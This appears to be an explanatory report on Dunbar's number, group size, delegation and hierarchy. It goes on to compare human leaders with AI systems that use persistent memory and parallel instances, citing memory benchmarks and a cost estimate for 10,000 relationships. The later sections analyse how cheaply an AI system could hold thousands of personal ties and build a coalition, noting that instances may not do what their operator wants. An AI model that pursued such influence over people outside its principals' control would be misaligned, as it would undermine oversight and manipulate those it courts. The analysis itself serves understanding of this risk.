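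Gonçalves and colleagues also simulated users who could keep only a limited number of messages waiting for a reply. The simulation produced a similar peak, which moved in proportion to that limit. This shows how limited capacity could produce the Twitter pattern, but the number of contacts at the peak depends on the limit the researchers chose.

### The scale-up method

Few people could list everyone they know, and a survey that asked them to try would take hours. The network scale-up method instead asks how many people they know in small groups of known size. Lubbers, Völker and Bojanowski (2026), in *From hidden populations to social structure*, trace the method to a 1989 attempt to estimate how many people died in the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. The anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and his colleagues reasoned that victims should make up the same share of people's acquaintances as of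 the population. If researchers already know the size of a group, they can use the same reasoning to estimate how many acquaintances someone has.

Suppose a country has 50 million inhabitants, and 1.5 million of them have one of 20 fairly rare first names. That is 3% of the population. Maria goes through the names and finds that she knows 15 such people. If her acquaintances are typical of the country, those 15 are 3% of everyone she knows:

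estimated network size = (15 / 1,500,000) × 50,000,000 = 500

The estimate for one person is rough. Its standard error by the usual formula is √500 × √(0.97 / 0.03), or about 127, so her true number could easily be 350 or 700. Asking about a single name would be much less accurate, because someone who knew nobody with that name would appear to know nobody. Averaging over a large sample removes most of this random error.

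Other errors don't average out. Respondents may not know that an acquaintance has diabetes, so questions about people with diabetes would make their networks look too small. People also mix unevenly, so nurses tend to know more nurses than farmers do. When a group is large, respondents forget some of its members. In *How Many People Do You Know?* (2010), McCormick, Salganik and Zheng developed a statistical model to deal with these problems and applied it to a sample of 1,370 adults. They recommended asking about first names that each belong to 0.1% to 0.2% of the population, because most people know their acquaintances' names and rare names are easier to count. A well-chosen set of names can also balance men and women and different generations, but it may still work badly for ethnic minorities with different naming customs.

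Counts of this kind are well above 150. In *Comparing two methods for estimating network size* (2001), McCarty, Killworth and colleagues got an average of about 291 from a national sample of Americans. They got nearly the same number by asking respondents how many people they knew in each of several categories, such as relatives and co-workers, and adding up the answers. Lubbers and colleagues followed the advice on first names in a survey of about 2,500 people in Spain and got an average of about 530, which they describe as comparable to American estimates. *Estimating the prevalence alcohol use disorder and relapse risks in Kermanshah Province*, an Iranian study of alcohol use, uses an average of 308 for Iran, taken from earlier research.

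It isn't clear why the American figure of 291 is so much lower than the Spanish one. McCarty and colleagues asked about groups such as people with diabetes, whose acquaintances may not know they have it, and this would have lowered the estimate. But their other method didn't depend on such groups and gave the same result. People in the two countries might also know different numbers of people. Adding 291 and 530 to Dunbar's eleven rows would raise his average to about 193, but an average of such different kinds of count wouldn't mean much.

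### Who counts as someone you know

Most scale-up surveys use nearly the same definition of knowing someone, which *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2014) sets out. You know someone if you know each other, have been in contact within the past two years, and could get in touch if you needed to. Maria's dentist counts if she had a check-up 18 months ago. He wouldn't be one of Dunbar's 150, because he and Maria expect nothing from each other beyond dental care and payment.

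Dunbar and the scale-up researchers use the term "active network" differently. Dunbar counts people whom someone contacts at least once a year and has a personal relationship with. Scale-up researchers count anyone who satisfies the two-year definition. By that broader standard, the Spanish average of 530 is close to the 500 that Dunbar gives for friends and acquaintances together. The larger counts and his figure of 150 can therefore both be right.

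This reconciliation makes Dunbar's number harder to test. With layers at 50, 150, 500 and 1,500, almost any count will be near one of them, and researchers can usually find a definition to match. A stricter test would check for a marked change around the 150th person, for example in how much help people would give. Average network sizes can't show such a change, however many people researchers survey.

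### How many people someone can remember

People can recognise far more than 150 faces. *How many faces do people know?* (Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton, 2018) tested 25 students, mostly in their twenties, for about five or six hours each. The students first spent an hour listing people they had met and whose faces they could picture. If they didn't know a name, a description such as "school janitor" was enough. They listed 362 people on average. Their pace fell from 40 people in the first five minutes to 21 in the last five, and extending that decline to zero gave a projected total of 549. In a similar session on famous people, they listed 290, with a projected total of 395.

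Recalling a face is harder than recognising one, so Jenkins and colleagues then showed the students two photographs of each of 3,441 public figures. A face counted only if the student recognised it in both photographs. The students recognised 4.62 famous faces for every one they had recalled. Jenkins and colleagues scaled up the combined recall total of 944 in that proportion to get an estimate of 4,240 known faces, which they rounded up to 5,000. Estimates for individual students ranged from about 1,000 to 10,000.

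The estimate depends on a small sample and on a ratio measured only with famous faces. If the same ratio holds for people the students had met, the students would recognise about 2,500 of them. Even the 549 people they could have listed from memory are more than three times Dunbar's number. Jenkins and colleagues estimated how many faces the students knew and did not look for an upper limit on how many they could learn.

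Recognising a face isn't essential to a relationship either. *This condition impacts every aspect of my life* reports a survey of 29 people with developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces. They had families and close friends, but half thought they could reliably recognise no more than seven people out of context, and only 45% said they always recognised their three closest friends when meeting them unexpectedly.

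Maria has to remember much more about Tom than his face, and none of these tests measured how many people's jobs, worries and quarrels someone can keep track of. Lubbers and colleagues mention that people may reduce the burden by storing relationships in compressed form. For example, remembering that four people are siblings saves having to remember six separate relationships between them. But people can remember many more acquaintances than they see regularly, so the limit of 150 is unlikely to come from being unable to remember who people are.

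### Where the time goes

Time is a more likely constraint, because close relationships take so much of it. The closest five people get 40% of someone's social effort, so each of them gets about as much as 27 people in the outermost layer combined. Someone with 20 hours a week for socializing would spend about 96 minutes a week with each of the closest five, and less than four minutes a week, or about three hours a year, with each of the outermost 135.

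Maria could spend the same 20 hours on very different networks. If she gave everyone the time she now gives a person in the outermost layer, she could keep up with about 340 people but would have no close friends. If she gave everyone the time she gives each of her closest five, she could keep up with only 12. So a fixed amount of time limits which combinations of relationships she can have, but doesn't by itself limit her to 150 people.

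People seem to keep dividing their effort in much the same way even when the individuals change. MacCarron and colleagues cite a 2014 study of phone calls by Saramäki and colleagues, who found that a person's pattern of calling stayed much the same as new contacts replaced old ones. In his 2025 article, Dunbar reports that people replace about one of their closest five every ten years, while up to 30% of people in the other layers move to a different layer or drop out each year. A new close friend therefore tends to take over an existing share of someone's time, as we would expect if the total were fixed. Habit could produce the same pattern, since someone who likes to have one confidant may look for another when the first moves away.

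Dunbar and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people with more relationships (extroverts, in one study) felt less close to each person on average. They cite work on mobile phone use by Miritello and colleagues (2013) for the claim that time is limited, so people must choose between giving a lot of it to a few contacts and a little to many. Lower average closeness doesn't prove that old friendships weakened, because adding acquaintances would lower the average even if those friendships stayed just as close.

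In *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers*, researchers asked 906 Americans recruited online how they divided their "energy" among their relationships. On average, participants gave 58% to the closest five people, 25% to the next ten and 17% to the remaining 135. The share given to the closest five varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Extroverts didn't divide their energy differently from introverts. People with higher self-esteem gave slightly less to the closest five and slightly more to the next ten.

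These answers can't confirm the layers, because the researchers had already told participants that people can maintain only about 150 relationships. They had also described the three circles and said that people talk to the first weekly and the second monthly. A participant could have given a plausible answer from that description alone. The description is less able to explain why participants' answers differed, since everyone had read the same text. Those differences suggest that the usual division of effort is an average over people with quite different priorities.

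### How a fixed budget could produce layers

Tamarit and colleagues (2018) proposed a model in which the layers result from dividing a fixed budget among ties of different cost. As Dunbar explains it, each person has a total amount of time or effort and a certain number of relationships. Relationships in closer layers cost more. The model then gives the most likely way of arranging the relationships so that their costs add up to the budget. The expected share of relationships in layer k is

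share of layer k = e^(−μ s_k) / Σ e^(−μ s_j)

where s_k is the cost of one relationship in that layer and the sum runs over all the layers. The value of μ depends on how much the person can afford to spend per relationship. When μ is positive, cheap ties are the most common. When it is negative, expensive ones are.

Suppose Maria has 135 hours a month, and that a close friend costs five hours, an ordinary friend three and a casual friend one. The model gives the following networks, depending on how many people she has relationships with:

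| Relationships | Close friends | Ordinary friends | Casual friends | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 9 | 18 | 36 | 0.35 |
| 45 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 35 | 20 | 10 | 5 | −0.35 |

Maria spends all 135 hours in every row. With 63 relationships, she can spend an average of only about two hours on each, so most of them have to be casual. With 35, she can spend nearly four hours on each and has more close friends than casual ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

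The model therefore predicts that people with few ties will have mostly close relationships. Dunbar reports that a comparison of migrants and other residents in Spain supported this prediction. Migrants usually had fewer people to choose from, and most had reversed networks, whereas most other residents had the usual kind. He takes this to mean that people with time to spare prefer to spend it on their closest relationships. The model doesn't test that preference, because it assumes that everyone uses the whole budget. Migrants might also have mainly close ties because they moved with relatives or depend on a few people for help.

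The model explains why a person might have a few close ties and many weak ones, but not why the total should be 150, because the number of relationships is an input. The total resource available and the amount each relationship uses are also inputs. The mathematics is the same whether closer relationships take more time, attention or memory, so a good fit to the layers can't show which resource is scarce.

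An earlier simulation suggests that limited time alone doesn't produce human-like layers. Sutcliffe and colleagues simulated 300 individuals who divided their time between finding food and socialising, and who differed in whether they preferred close or distant ties. In each generation, the least successful fifth died and were replaced by copies of the most successful fifth. Across more than 3,000 runs with different costs and benefits, the most common outcome was a society of small groups with a few strong ties. Layers of about the human sizes appeared in fewer than 1% of runs. They required plenty of spare time, high mortality, large differences in reproductive success and a preference for some partners over others.

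### A ceiling, an average or a trade-off

In the phone records, people's networks don't bunch together just below a particular size, although they should if people could not exceed a fixed number of relationships. The number of contacts follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of people with far more than the average, including some with almost 500. MacCarron and colleagues note that this distribution can arise when networks grow at the same percentage rate whatever their size. A ceiling would slow the growth of the largest ones. However, they didn't follow the growth of individual networks, and someone who calls 500 people may do so for work and have an ordinary number of friends.

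Averages also depend on how many people respondents have the chance to meet. In the Spanish survey, the number of acquaintances varied with age, gender, education and income, and part of the difference came from having a job or belonging to associations. Someone who retires may know fewer people a few years later, even with the same mental capacity and more free time. An average of 530, or of 150, therefore reflects people's circumstances as well as their capacity.

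Some of the evidence does suggest that large networks are harder to extend. Two-way ties on Twitter levelled off at 200 to 300. Dunbar and colleagues also cite a study of e-mail among physicists, in which communities gained members much more slowly once they passed 200 people. These findings fit a gradual trade-off better than a ceiling at 150. Each additional relationship leaves less time for the others, so the number a person has depends on how close they want those relationships to be and how much time they have for them.

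Time seems to be the first limit on close relationships, since 12 of them would use up all the time Maria has. It is less clear what limits the weakest ties. A yearly message takes a few minutes, and people can recognise thousands of faces, so neither time nor memory for faces would stop someone from adding a 151st contact of this kind. People may not want one. They may also lack the attention to follow another person's life, but phone and message records can't show this because they measure how often people were in touch, not how closely they listened.

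Dunbar and colleagues cite a finding that heavy users of social networking sites had offline networks no larger than those of casual users. The sites make it quicker to send a message and easier to remember a birthday, so if those were the main obstacles to keeping more relationships, heavy users should have been able to keep more. But people chose how much to use the sites, and heavy users might have had smaller networks without them.

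## How leaders and organizations have reached more people than they can know

Presidents, generals and company directors lead far more people than they have ever met, because rank, rules and shared identity, as well as personal ties, hold groups together. But part of the case for Dunbar's number rests on groups that supposedly stop growing at about 150 people, or have to reorganize once they pass that size.

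### Groups that supposedly stop near 150

In 1993, Dunbar compared human groups with the size he had predicted from primate brains, 147.8 people, without specifying in advance which kind of group should match. He expected anthropologists to dispute any choice, so he asked whether "any groups at all" were consistently of the right size. Across 21 small-scale societies he found groupings of three sizes: overnight camps averaging 37.7 people, villages or clans averaging 148.4, and tribes averaging 1,154.7. The middle average, which he matched to his prediction, comes from only nine societies, with groups ranging from 90 to 221.5 people. For the Mae Enga of New Guinea he used the sub-clan, with 90 people, rather than the clan, with 350, which would have raised the average to 177.3. Having several levels to choose from makes a match easier to find, as it does with the layers of personal networks.

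The best-known example is the Hutterites, a Protestant sect whose members farm communally in Canada and the United States. They reportedly split a colony in two when it reaches 150 people. They reason that peer pressure alone can't keep order in a larger colony, and they would rather split than create a police force.

Hutterite colonies have split at a wide range of sizes. Alberti (2014), in *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, lists the sizes of 96 colonies when they split, from data collected by a researcher named Olsen. They ranged from 104 to 251 people and averaged 167, and 69 had more than 150. Most Hutterites live in smaller groups than these because a colony takes years to grow back after a split. *Transmission and prevention of influenza in Hutterites* reports 30,665 people on 341 colonies in Canada, or about 90 each.

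Alberti fitted a curve to these data to find the colony size at which strain becomes critical, and got 127. But the curve compares colonies about to split, which averaged 167 people, with colonies that had just split, which averaged 84, so any dividing line between them will fall near the middle. If Hutterites waited until they had 300 people and then divided into halves of 150, the same method would put the critical size at around 225. The result therefore reflects how Hutterites split their colonies, and can't show that 127 or 150 people is the most that humans can manage.

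Army companies vary even more. Dunbar's table lists 80 men in England in about 1670, 223 in the US Army of 1940, and anything from 100 to 300 in sixteenth-century Spain. The ten twentieth-century entries average 179.6. Dunbar argues that commanders found this size by trial and error, because failures of coordination on a battlefield have such serious consequences. That is plausible, but armies also have squads of about 10, platoons of 30 to 40 and units much larger than a company. He picked the company because it is the smallest unit that operates independently. Its men follow officers' orders, so its size reflects how many men a command structure can coordinate and is weak evidence of how many friends a soldier can keep.

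Two other studies estimated how large a settlement can grow before it needs formal roles or officials. The anthropologist Anthony Forge studied farming communities in New Guinea and found that above 150 people, ties of blood and marriage no longer kept a settlement together without formal roles. Raoul Naroll compared 30 societies and found that settlements above 500 people needed officials with authority. Dunbar reconciles the two figures by pointing out that Naroll used each society's largest settlement. The average settlement would therefore be smaller, perhaps not far from 150 people, though Dunbar doesn't calculate it.

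Dunbar's number has also begun to influence how organizations size their groups, and a group limited to 150 people because of the number is not evidence that Dunbar was right. *Are we sure we can groom beyond Dunbar's number?*, a post introducing an online debate, reports that the Swedish administration drew on the social brain hypothesis when it reorganized its tax collectors in 2007.

### Splitting up or getting organized

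Forge and Naroll both described settlements that kept growing after they changed how they were run. Alberti cites a comparison between two South American peoples. Yanomama villages split when they exceed about 200 inhabitants, while Kayapó villages reach 600 to 800. The Kayapó divide their villages into nested segments, so nobody has to deal with everyone else at once.

The archaeologist Gregory Johnson used the term "scalar stress" for the conflict that builds up as groups grow. He thought it came from decision-making, because discussion takes too long and decisions get worse once more than about six parties have to agree. A group can respond by splitting, or by organizing its members into about six larger units that each reach agreement internally first. The Hutterites do some of this even in colonies of ordinary size. All the baptized married men vote on major policies, and a council of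 five to seven of them runs the colony.

At Jiangzhai, a Neolithic village in China, archaeologists estimate that the population rose from 105 to 255 and later fell to 71. The inhabitants built five oversized halls, probably for gatherings, only in the period when the village was largest. Around Lake Titicaca in Bolivia, early villages stopped splitting once people had built places for shared ritual. Population estimates for sites this old are rough, but both cases suggest that people can respond to crowding by creating institutions.

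The size at which groups need leaders or formal institutions depends on what they do together. *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* puts it at about 50 for hunter-gatherers living in one place, the point at which homicide would account for half of all adult deaths. *Why did doctrinal religions first appear in the Northern Subtropical Zone?* cites work suggesting that more formal religions emerge in communities of around 400. For *The fractal structure of communities of practice*, Webber and Dunbar (2020) surveyed members of 130 professional groups formed to share expertise at work. Groups of up to about 40 could run without leaders, but every larger group had one or two people in charge or a team of about five to ten. The sample came from one consultant's mailing list and Twitter followers, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere.

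These groups also met less often the larger they were. Groups of about 5 met once every 13 days, groups of about 150 once every 46 days, and groups of about 1,500 once every eight months. People in a group of about 1,500 can share a profession and some knowledge, but few of them will get to know each other at the meetings.

### What delegation gains and loses

Suppose Maria runs for mayor. She has 150 supporters whom she knows personally, Tom among them, and each of them knows 150 other people. At second hand she can reach

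150 × 150 = 22,500 people

and at third hand more than three million. These are upper limits, because friends tend to have friends in common. If only 50 of each supporter's contacts are new to the campaign, the second-hand total drops to 7,500. That is still 50 times as many people as Maria knows.

Maria has less influence over people with each additional step between them. Tom's sister votes for Maria because Tom asked her to, and if Tom falls out with Maria, his sister will probably side with him. Maria also learns less about what people think. Listening to each of 22,500 people for one minute would take 375 hours, so she has to rely on her supporters' summaries, and Tom may leave out complaints about himself. She also cannot check what he promises people on her behalf. If four in five people do as they are asked at each step, 64% of the people two steps away will act, or 14,400 out of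 22,500. After six steps, the share falls to 26%.

Delegation has an advantage over direct contact on the same scale because a strong tie to someone the leader has recruited can matter more than a weak tie to the leader. If Maria leads a group and recruits Tom, his sister would hardly notice a yearly message from Maria, but she trusts Tom and sees him often.

Large companies use many more steps than two, because supervising someone means following their work closely, and few managers could do that for 150 people. The number one manager can handle is nearer to the inner layers of a personal network. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* (Lera and Sornette, 2019) describes a pattern found in many Fortune 500 companies. Each vice-president has 8 or 9 senior directors, each of whom has 6 to 8 directors, and so on down through lead managers, managers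 and supervisors, who each have 8 to 14 employees. Multiplying the smallest number at each level gives 23,040 employees under one vice-president, about as many people as Maria reached, but six steps away instead of two.

### Why coordination costs lead to hierarchy

Lera and Sornette explain hierarchies with a model of a group in which everyone deals with everyone else. If the group has N members, its net output is

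Π = μN^β − λN²

The first term is what the members produce. The constant μ measures how productive they are, and β measures how output grows with the number of members. If β is above 1, each newcomer also makes the others more productive. The second term is the burden of coordination. It rises with the square of N because a group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and λ reflects how much each pair adds.

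When β is below 2, cost eventually outgrows output. The best size is the one at which another member adds as much cost as output, so the derivative of Π is zero:

μβN^(β−1) − 2λN = 0

N^(2−β) = μβ / 2λ

N* = (μβ / 2λ)^(1/(2−β))

Lera and Sornette set β at about 1.5, a value from research on open-source software projects, where output grew faster than the number of developers in groups of up to 30 to 50 people. The formula then becomes N* = (0.75 μ/λ)². They worked out the ratio μ/λ, about 16, from Dunbar's number, so the resulting best size of 144 is necessarily close to that number and isn't evidence for either the model or Dunbar's number. They also apply a value of β measured in small groups to much larger ones.

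This formula has another problem as an explanation for groups of 150. It finds the size at which a group's total output is highest, but output per member peaks at a much smaller size, 64 people when the ratio is 16. A member of a group of 64 gets a third more than a member of a group of 144, so people free to split up would do so long before their group reached 144.

The model is more useful for showing what happens when a group stays flat and keeps growing. With the same numbers, net output falls to zero at 256 people and is negative beyond that. Real organizations avoid this because their members don't all deal with each other. They form subgroups, and one representative of each deals with the representatives of the rest. If N₁ subgroups have N₀ members each, the cost of coordination is proportional to

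N₀² × N₁ + N₁²

For 22,500 people in a flat group, the coordination effort is 22,500², or about 506 million units. Dividing them into 625 subgroups of 36, each with a representative, reduces it to about 1.2 million, less than 1/400 as much. The 625 representatives are still too many to deal with each other easily, so they need their own representatives. As an organization adds levels, the total effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of members instead of its square. Net output can then keep rising in proportion to size, so the organization has no natural maximum size.

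Members of a large hierarchy may still produce less than members of a small group. In one of Lera and Sornette's examples, output per person is highest in an organization of 15. In very large organizations it is about a third lower, though still 67% above what people produce alone. The model probably overstates the output of hierarchies, because it assumes that representatives pass on what their groups know without distorting it and have no ambitions of their own. It doesn't account for representatives who leave out complaints, as Tom did.

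Lera and Sornette suggest that digital networks and artificial intelligence might raise μ and so allow larger groups. Doubling μ or halving λ would quadruple the best group size. Both results apply to groups whose members all deal with each other, helped by software. An AI system that talks separately to thousands of people has a different structure, and its workload grows only in proportion to their number.

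### Whether culture makes up for the brain

In 2011 the anthropologists Jan de Ruiter, Gavin Weston and Stephen Lyon argued that the size of the neocortex can't be the main explanation for how people form and manage complex groups. Their article in *American Anthropologist*, also titled *Dunbar's number*, concentrates on humans, who can use culture to manage information, rather than on other primates. They compare group sizes and kinship terms across societies.

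Kinship terms partly relieve people of the need to keep track of individual relationships. In many societies, one word covers both a brother and a wide range of male cousins. When a man meets a stranger and finds that the word applies to him, he already knows what they owe each other, even though they have no shared history.

Moffett (2019) goes further and describes human societies as anonymous, because their members needn't know each other at all. They use shared labels to recognize who belongs. He proposes that a society can grow as long as its labels remain stable enough, which is how some have reached a billion people.

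Dunbar wrote in 1993 that his limit applies to groups that depend on personal contact. He agreed that language lets people build larger groups by sorting others into types. Someone who has never met a particular bishop or sheriff can see the collar or the badge and know how to behave. He added that groups built this way are less cohesive and that large empires have tended to collapse.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Neither thinks a country consists of personal relationships, and both would expect a leader with offices, ranks and a flag to gather more followers than any individual could know. They disagree about whether the brain sets the limit on personal relationships. Dunbar's answer makes that harder to test, because he can attribute any group larger than 150 to badges and ranks.

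The agreement matters more for the argument about AI. Maintaining more personal ties than any human would not by itself let an AI build a larger coalition than humans can, because humans have built coalitions of millions by other means for centuries.

### Names, files and appointment books

Leaders have also found ways to extend their own memories. A Roman candidate for office could take along a *nomenclator*, a slave who told him the names of the people they met so that he could greet them as acquaintances. James Farley, who managed Franklin Roosevelt's first two presidential campaigns, kept files on the families and interests of people he had met, and read the files before meeting them again. The banker David Rockefeller kept a card index of when and where he had met his contacts.

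These aids did some of what persistent memory does for an AI system. They let someone resume an acquaintance after years as if it had never lapsed. Because the other person didn't know about them, they could also make a weak tie look like a stronger one. People would have been less flattered when Farley asked about their daughter if they had known he had just read a file.

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool was also interested in politicians' contacts. He and the mathematician Manfred Kochen wrote "Contacts and Influence" (1978), which circulated as a manuscript for years before publication. They wanted to know how likely a chain of acquaintances is to link two people picked at random, which depends on how many people each person knows. Pool also supervised Rosenthal's thesis, *Acquaintances and contacts of Franklin Roosevelt*, which covers the first 86 days of 1934. Few people's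 contacts are as well documented as Roosevelt's. *Franklin D. Roosevelt Diary and Itineraries* (2021) describes an hour-by-hour record, from January 1933 to April 1945, of the individuals and groups he met, his Cabinet meetings and press conferences, and his official telephone calls.

A count based on an appointment book differs from the personal networks in the last section because it includes a delegation that shook the president's hand once and reporters who stood at the back of a press conference, and it may miss an old friend who wrote letters. An appointment book does record well how a leader divided his time, and no file or card index could give him more of it.

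### What stays scarce for a leader with staff

If Maria wins and spends her whole working year, 60 hours a week for 50 weeks, talking with her 22,500 supporters one at a time, each of them gets eight minutes a year, however good her files are.

She could hire people to talk to supporters for her. Giving each supporter 20 minutes a week would take 7,500 hours a week, or about 188 full-time employees. With one manager for every ten employees, she would also need 19 managers and somebody to manage them. Few politicians could pay for this. The supporters would also get to know Maria's employees instead of Maria, and an employee who left could take their goodwill with them. Even the best organizers have plans of their own, as Farley did when he broke with Roosevelt over a third term and sought the Democratic nomination himself in 1940.

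An AI system therefore differs from a well-organized leader more in the cost and loyalty of its staff than in memory. Extra instances require computing power instead of salaries, and they have no careers to advance or old friends to take with them, although they may still fail to do what their operator wants. If a human leader uses the system as staff, supporters will still know that they aren't talking to the leader, and the leader will depend on the company that runs the system much as Roosevelt depended on Farley. If people have the relationship with the AI itself, there is no deputy in between, and the losses that come with each step of delegation don't arise in the same way.

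But 22,500 separate relationships with an AI would also lack the ties between supporters that delegation provides. Tom's sister knows Tom and other people who support Maria. They can see if Tom's sister misses a meeting, and they will ask her about it. The Hutterites keep order through this kind of pressure between neighbours. People who each talk only to an AI can't put pressure on one another or see how many others are willing to act. The AI could introduce them to each other, but they could then organize without it.

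## What memory and parallel instances let an AI system do

An AI system could replace the staff Maria would need to keep up with thousands of supporters. Talking to 10,000 people would cost surprisingly little. Remembering them well is harder, because people's lives change and the records often go out of date. It is also unclear whether thousands of instances would act as one, the way a single leader with thousands of friends could.

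### How an assistant remembers someone

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Its weights don't change when it talks to someone, and Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, point out that the temporary state it builds up during a conversation disappears at the end. Persistent memory comes from a separate program. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, built a simple program of this kind to study where such memory goes wrong. Commercial assistants differ in the details, but the basic steps are probably much the same:

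1. Extract. Tom writes that he has started work at a hospital. A set of rules, or another language model, turns his message into a short fact and labels it with the person and the kind of fact, here Tom's employer.
2. Store. The program looks for an earlier fact with the same label. If it finds that Tom works at a bank, it marks that fact as out of date and keeps it only as history.
3. Retrieve. When Tom writes again, the program ranks the current facts by how well they match his message. It can compare the words themselves or numerical representations of their meaning, and it may favour recent facts.
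4. Insert. The program copies the highest-ranked facts into the context window beside Tom's new message, and the model uses both to write its reply.

In most of Deng and Sinchaisri's tests, the last step gave the model at most six facts and 800 characters, about as much as a long paragraph. The model therefore never receives most of what the program has stored about Tom. If the program fails to extract a fact, gives it the wrong label or ranks it below sixth, that fact has no effect on the reply.

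Deng and Sinchaisri give the example of a user writing to a colleague, Alex Chen, about a regular meeting. The program might supply the old time of 9:30 when the meeting has moved to 10:45, supply the time of a meeting with a different Alex, or find the right time too late for the model to use it.

To measure such errors, Deng and Sinchaisri generated messages containing facts that changed up to four times, hid them among 1,000 irrelevant messages, and checked what the program put in the context window. None of 1,200 queries brought up an outdated fact when the program used the labels to replace old facts, but 70.3% did when it ignored the labels, usually alongside the current fact. That figure is high partly because 80% of the facts in the test changed at least once. For a store in which 70% of facts never change, they estimated that 60% of queries would produce the current fact with no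 outdated or misattributed one beside it if the program ignored the labels, compared with 88% if it used them.

Correctly labeling which fact an update replaces is hard. When the program failed to connect one in five updates to the facts they replaced, 37% of queries returned something outdated. The program can also mistake two different facts for versions of the same one and discard a fact that is still true. At the same error rate, this mistake lost the current fact in 22.5% of queries. Deng and Sinchaisri also tested language models on LongMemEval, a public set of test conversations that has no such labels, and the models connected at most 6.2% of updates to the facts they replaced.

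Correct labels didn't prevent mix-ups between people with the same name. All 145 remaining errors were of this kind and came from the 223 queries with an ambiguous name. The people confused were mentioned in the same user's records, such as two colleagues called Alex, so the result doesn't mean that one user's details reached another user.

### Tests of long-term memory

The best-known tests of conversational memory, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, date from 2024. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), a paper on another memory system, reports that LoCoMo has 1,540 questions about conversations that run to hundreds of turns. LongMemEval has 500 questions, including some about facts that changed and some that a system should decline to answer because the user never gave the information. Both tests are much easier than keeping up with a friend. Uddin and colleagues found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85%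 of LongMemEval's require information from at most two earlier conversations. A good score shows that a system can find a remark, but following someone's life also requires combining many remarks and noticing which ones no longer apply.

Uddin and colleagues designed a harder test, Memora, with ten simulated people whose preferences, activities and goals change over a week, a month or a quarter. Its questions ask a system to remember facts, recommend something suitable, or reason from several facts to an answer. The score is

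score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

where P is the share of required facts that the answer includes and F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The penalty λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of facts of both kinds. Suppose an answer should include three current facts and avoid two outdated ones. If it includes all three but also one of the outdated ones, λ is 2/5 and the score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8, or 80 out of 100.

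Some of the results, out of 100, were:

| System | Remembering: week | Remembering: quarter | Recommending: week | Recommending: quarter | Reasoning: week | Reasoning: quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 72 | 41 | 35 | 35 | 2 | 5 |
| LangMem | 71 | 39 | 49 | 34 | 30 | 11 |
| MemoBase | 44 | 15 | 69 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 without a memory program | 25 | 23 | 55 | 53 | 5 | 1 |

The first three are memory programs, while GPT-5.2 received as much of the conversation history as its context window could hold. Every system Uddin and colleagues tested got worse at remembering as the history grew from a week to three months. Of the 25 wrong recommendations they examined, 16 came from a preference the person had since dropped. For example, a system suggested a historical biography to someone who had moved on from non-fiction to contemporary novels. In all 25 reasoning errors they examined,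 the system had retrieved only some of the facts it needed.

These scores probably understate what a current assistant could do for an ordinary user. All the memory programs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their answers. The simulated people also talked to the assistant about 22 times a day. Someone who had one conversation a day would need about five months to match the history in the weekly test, and more than five years to match the quarterly one.

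*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems notice changes that people never announce. In one example, a user says he enjoys cycling to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. He doesn't say he has stopped cycling, but a friend would know not to suggest it. Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios of this type with the help of language models, had experts check them, and put three types of question to each system. The first was whether the old fact was still true. The second assumed that it was, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan. The third was an ordinary request, such as help planning the week's commute, that the system could answer well only by taking the change into account.

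Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the whole history, did best among existing systems, with 55.2% of its answers correct. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%, and four of the five existing memory programs scored below 10%. Chao and colleagues built a program, CUPMEM, that checks each new message against the stored facts and looks for older facts that the message might affect. With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% without it.

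| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro: direct change | Gemini 3.1 Pro: knock-on change | CUPMEM: direct change | CUPMEM: knock-on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old fact still true? | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

A direct change affects the same kind of fact, as when someone who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a flat in Portland, while a knock-on change affects a different kind, as when a broken leg rules out cycling. CUPMEM scored higher overall, mainly by rejecting false assumptions, but Gemini did better on ordinary requests, which are closest to everyday conversation.

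LightMem, the best of the existing memory programs, retrieved the new information for about two-thirds of the ordinary requests, but 79% of the answers were still wrong even then. This supports Dunbar's view that relationships demand more than memory. However, Chao and colleagues chose hard cases, so the scores don't show how often an assistant makes such mistakes in ordinary use. They tested models released up to March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

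In Memora, an AI's memory got worse as one person's history grew longer and contained more changes. Adding 9,999 other people wouldn't make Tom's record any longer, as long as the system stored each person's record separately. A human who takes on more friends, by contrast, has less attention for each of them. These weaknesses in an AI's memory limit how well it can follow each person's life, but put no obvious limit on the number of people.

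Pooling users' records would give an AI system more chances to confuse one person with another. If one person in 100 has a particular first name, about 100 of 10,000 users would share it. The system could use account details to tell those users apart, but not the friends and relatives they mention.

### What 10,000 relationships would cost

Suppose that 10,000 people each have 20 exchanges a week with an AI system, where an exchange is one message and one reply. For each exchange, the model reads 8,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), including its instructions, the recent conversation and the stored facts. It writes 300. Prices vary widely between models, but suppose the operator pays $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written:

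exchanges = 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 a week

reading = 200,000 × 8,000 = 1.6 billion tokens = $3,200

writing = 200,000 × 300 = 60 million tokens = $600

total = $3,800 a week

The AI system would cost 38 cents per person a week, or about $20 a year. If human employees spent two minutes on each exchange, the same work would take about 6,700 hours a week, or 167 full-time jobs. The AI system would cost 57 cents for each hour of staff time it replaced.

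The result depends heavily on how much the model reads and how often people write:

| Change to the example | Cost per week | Cost per person per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,800 | $0.38 |
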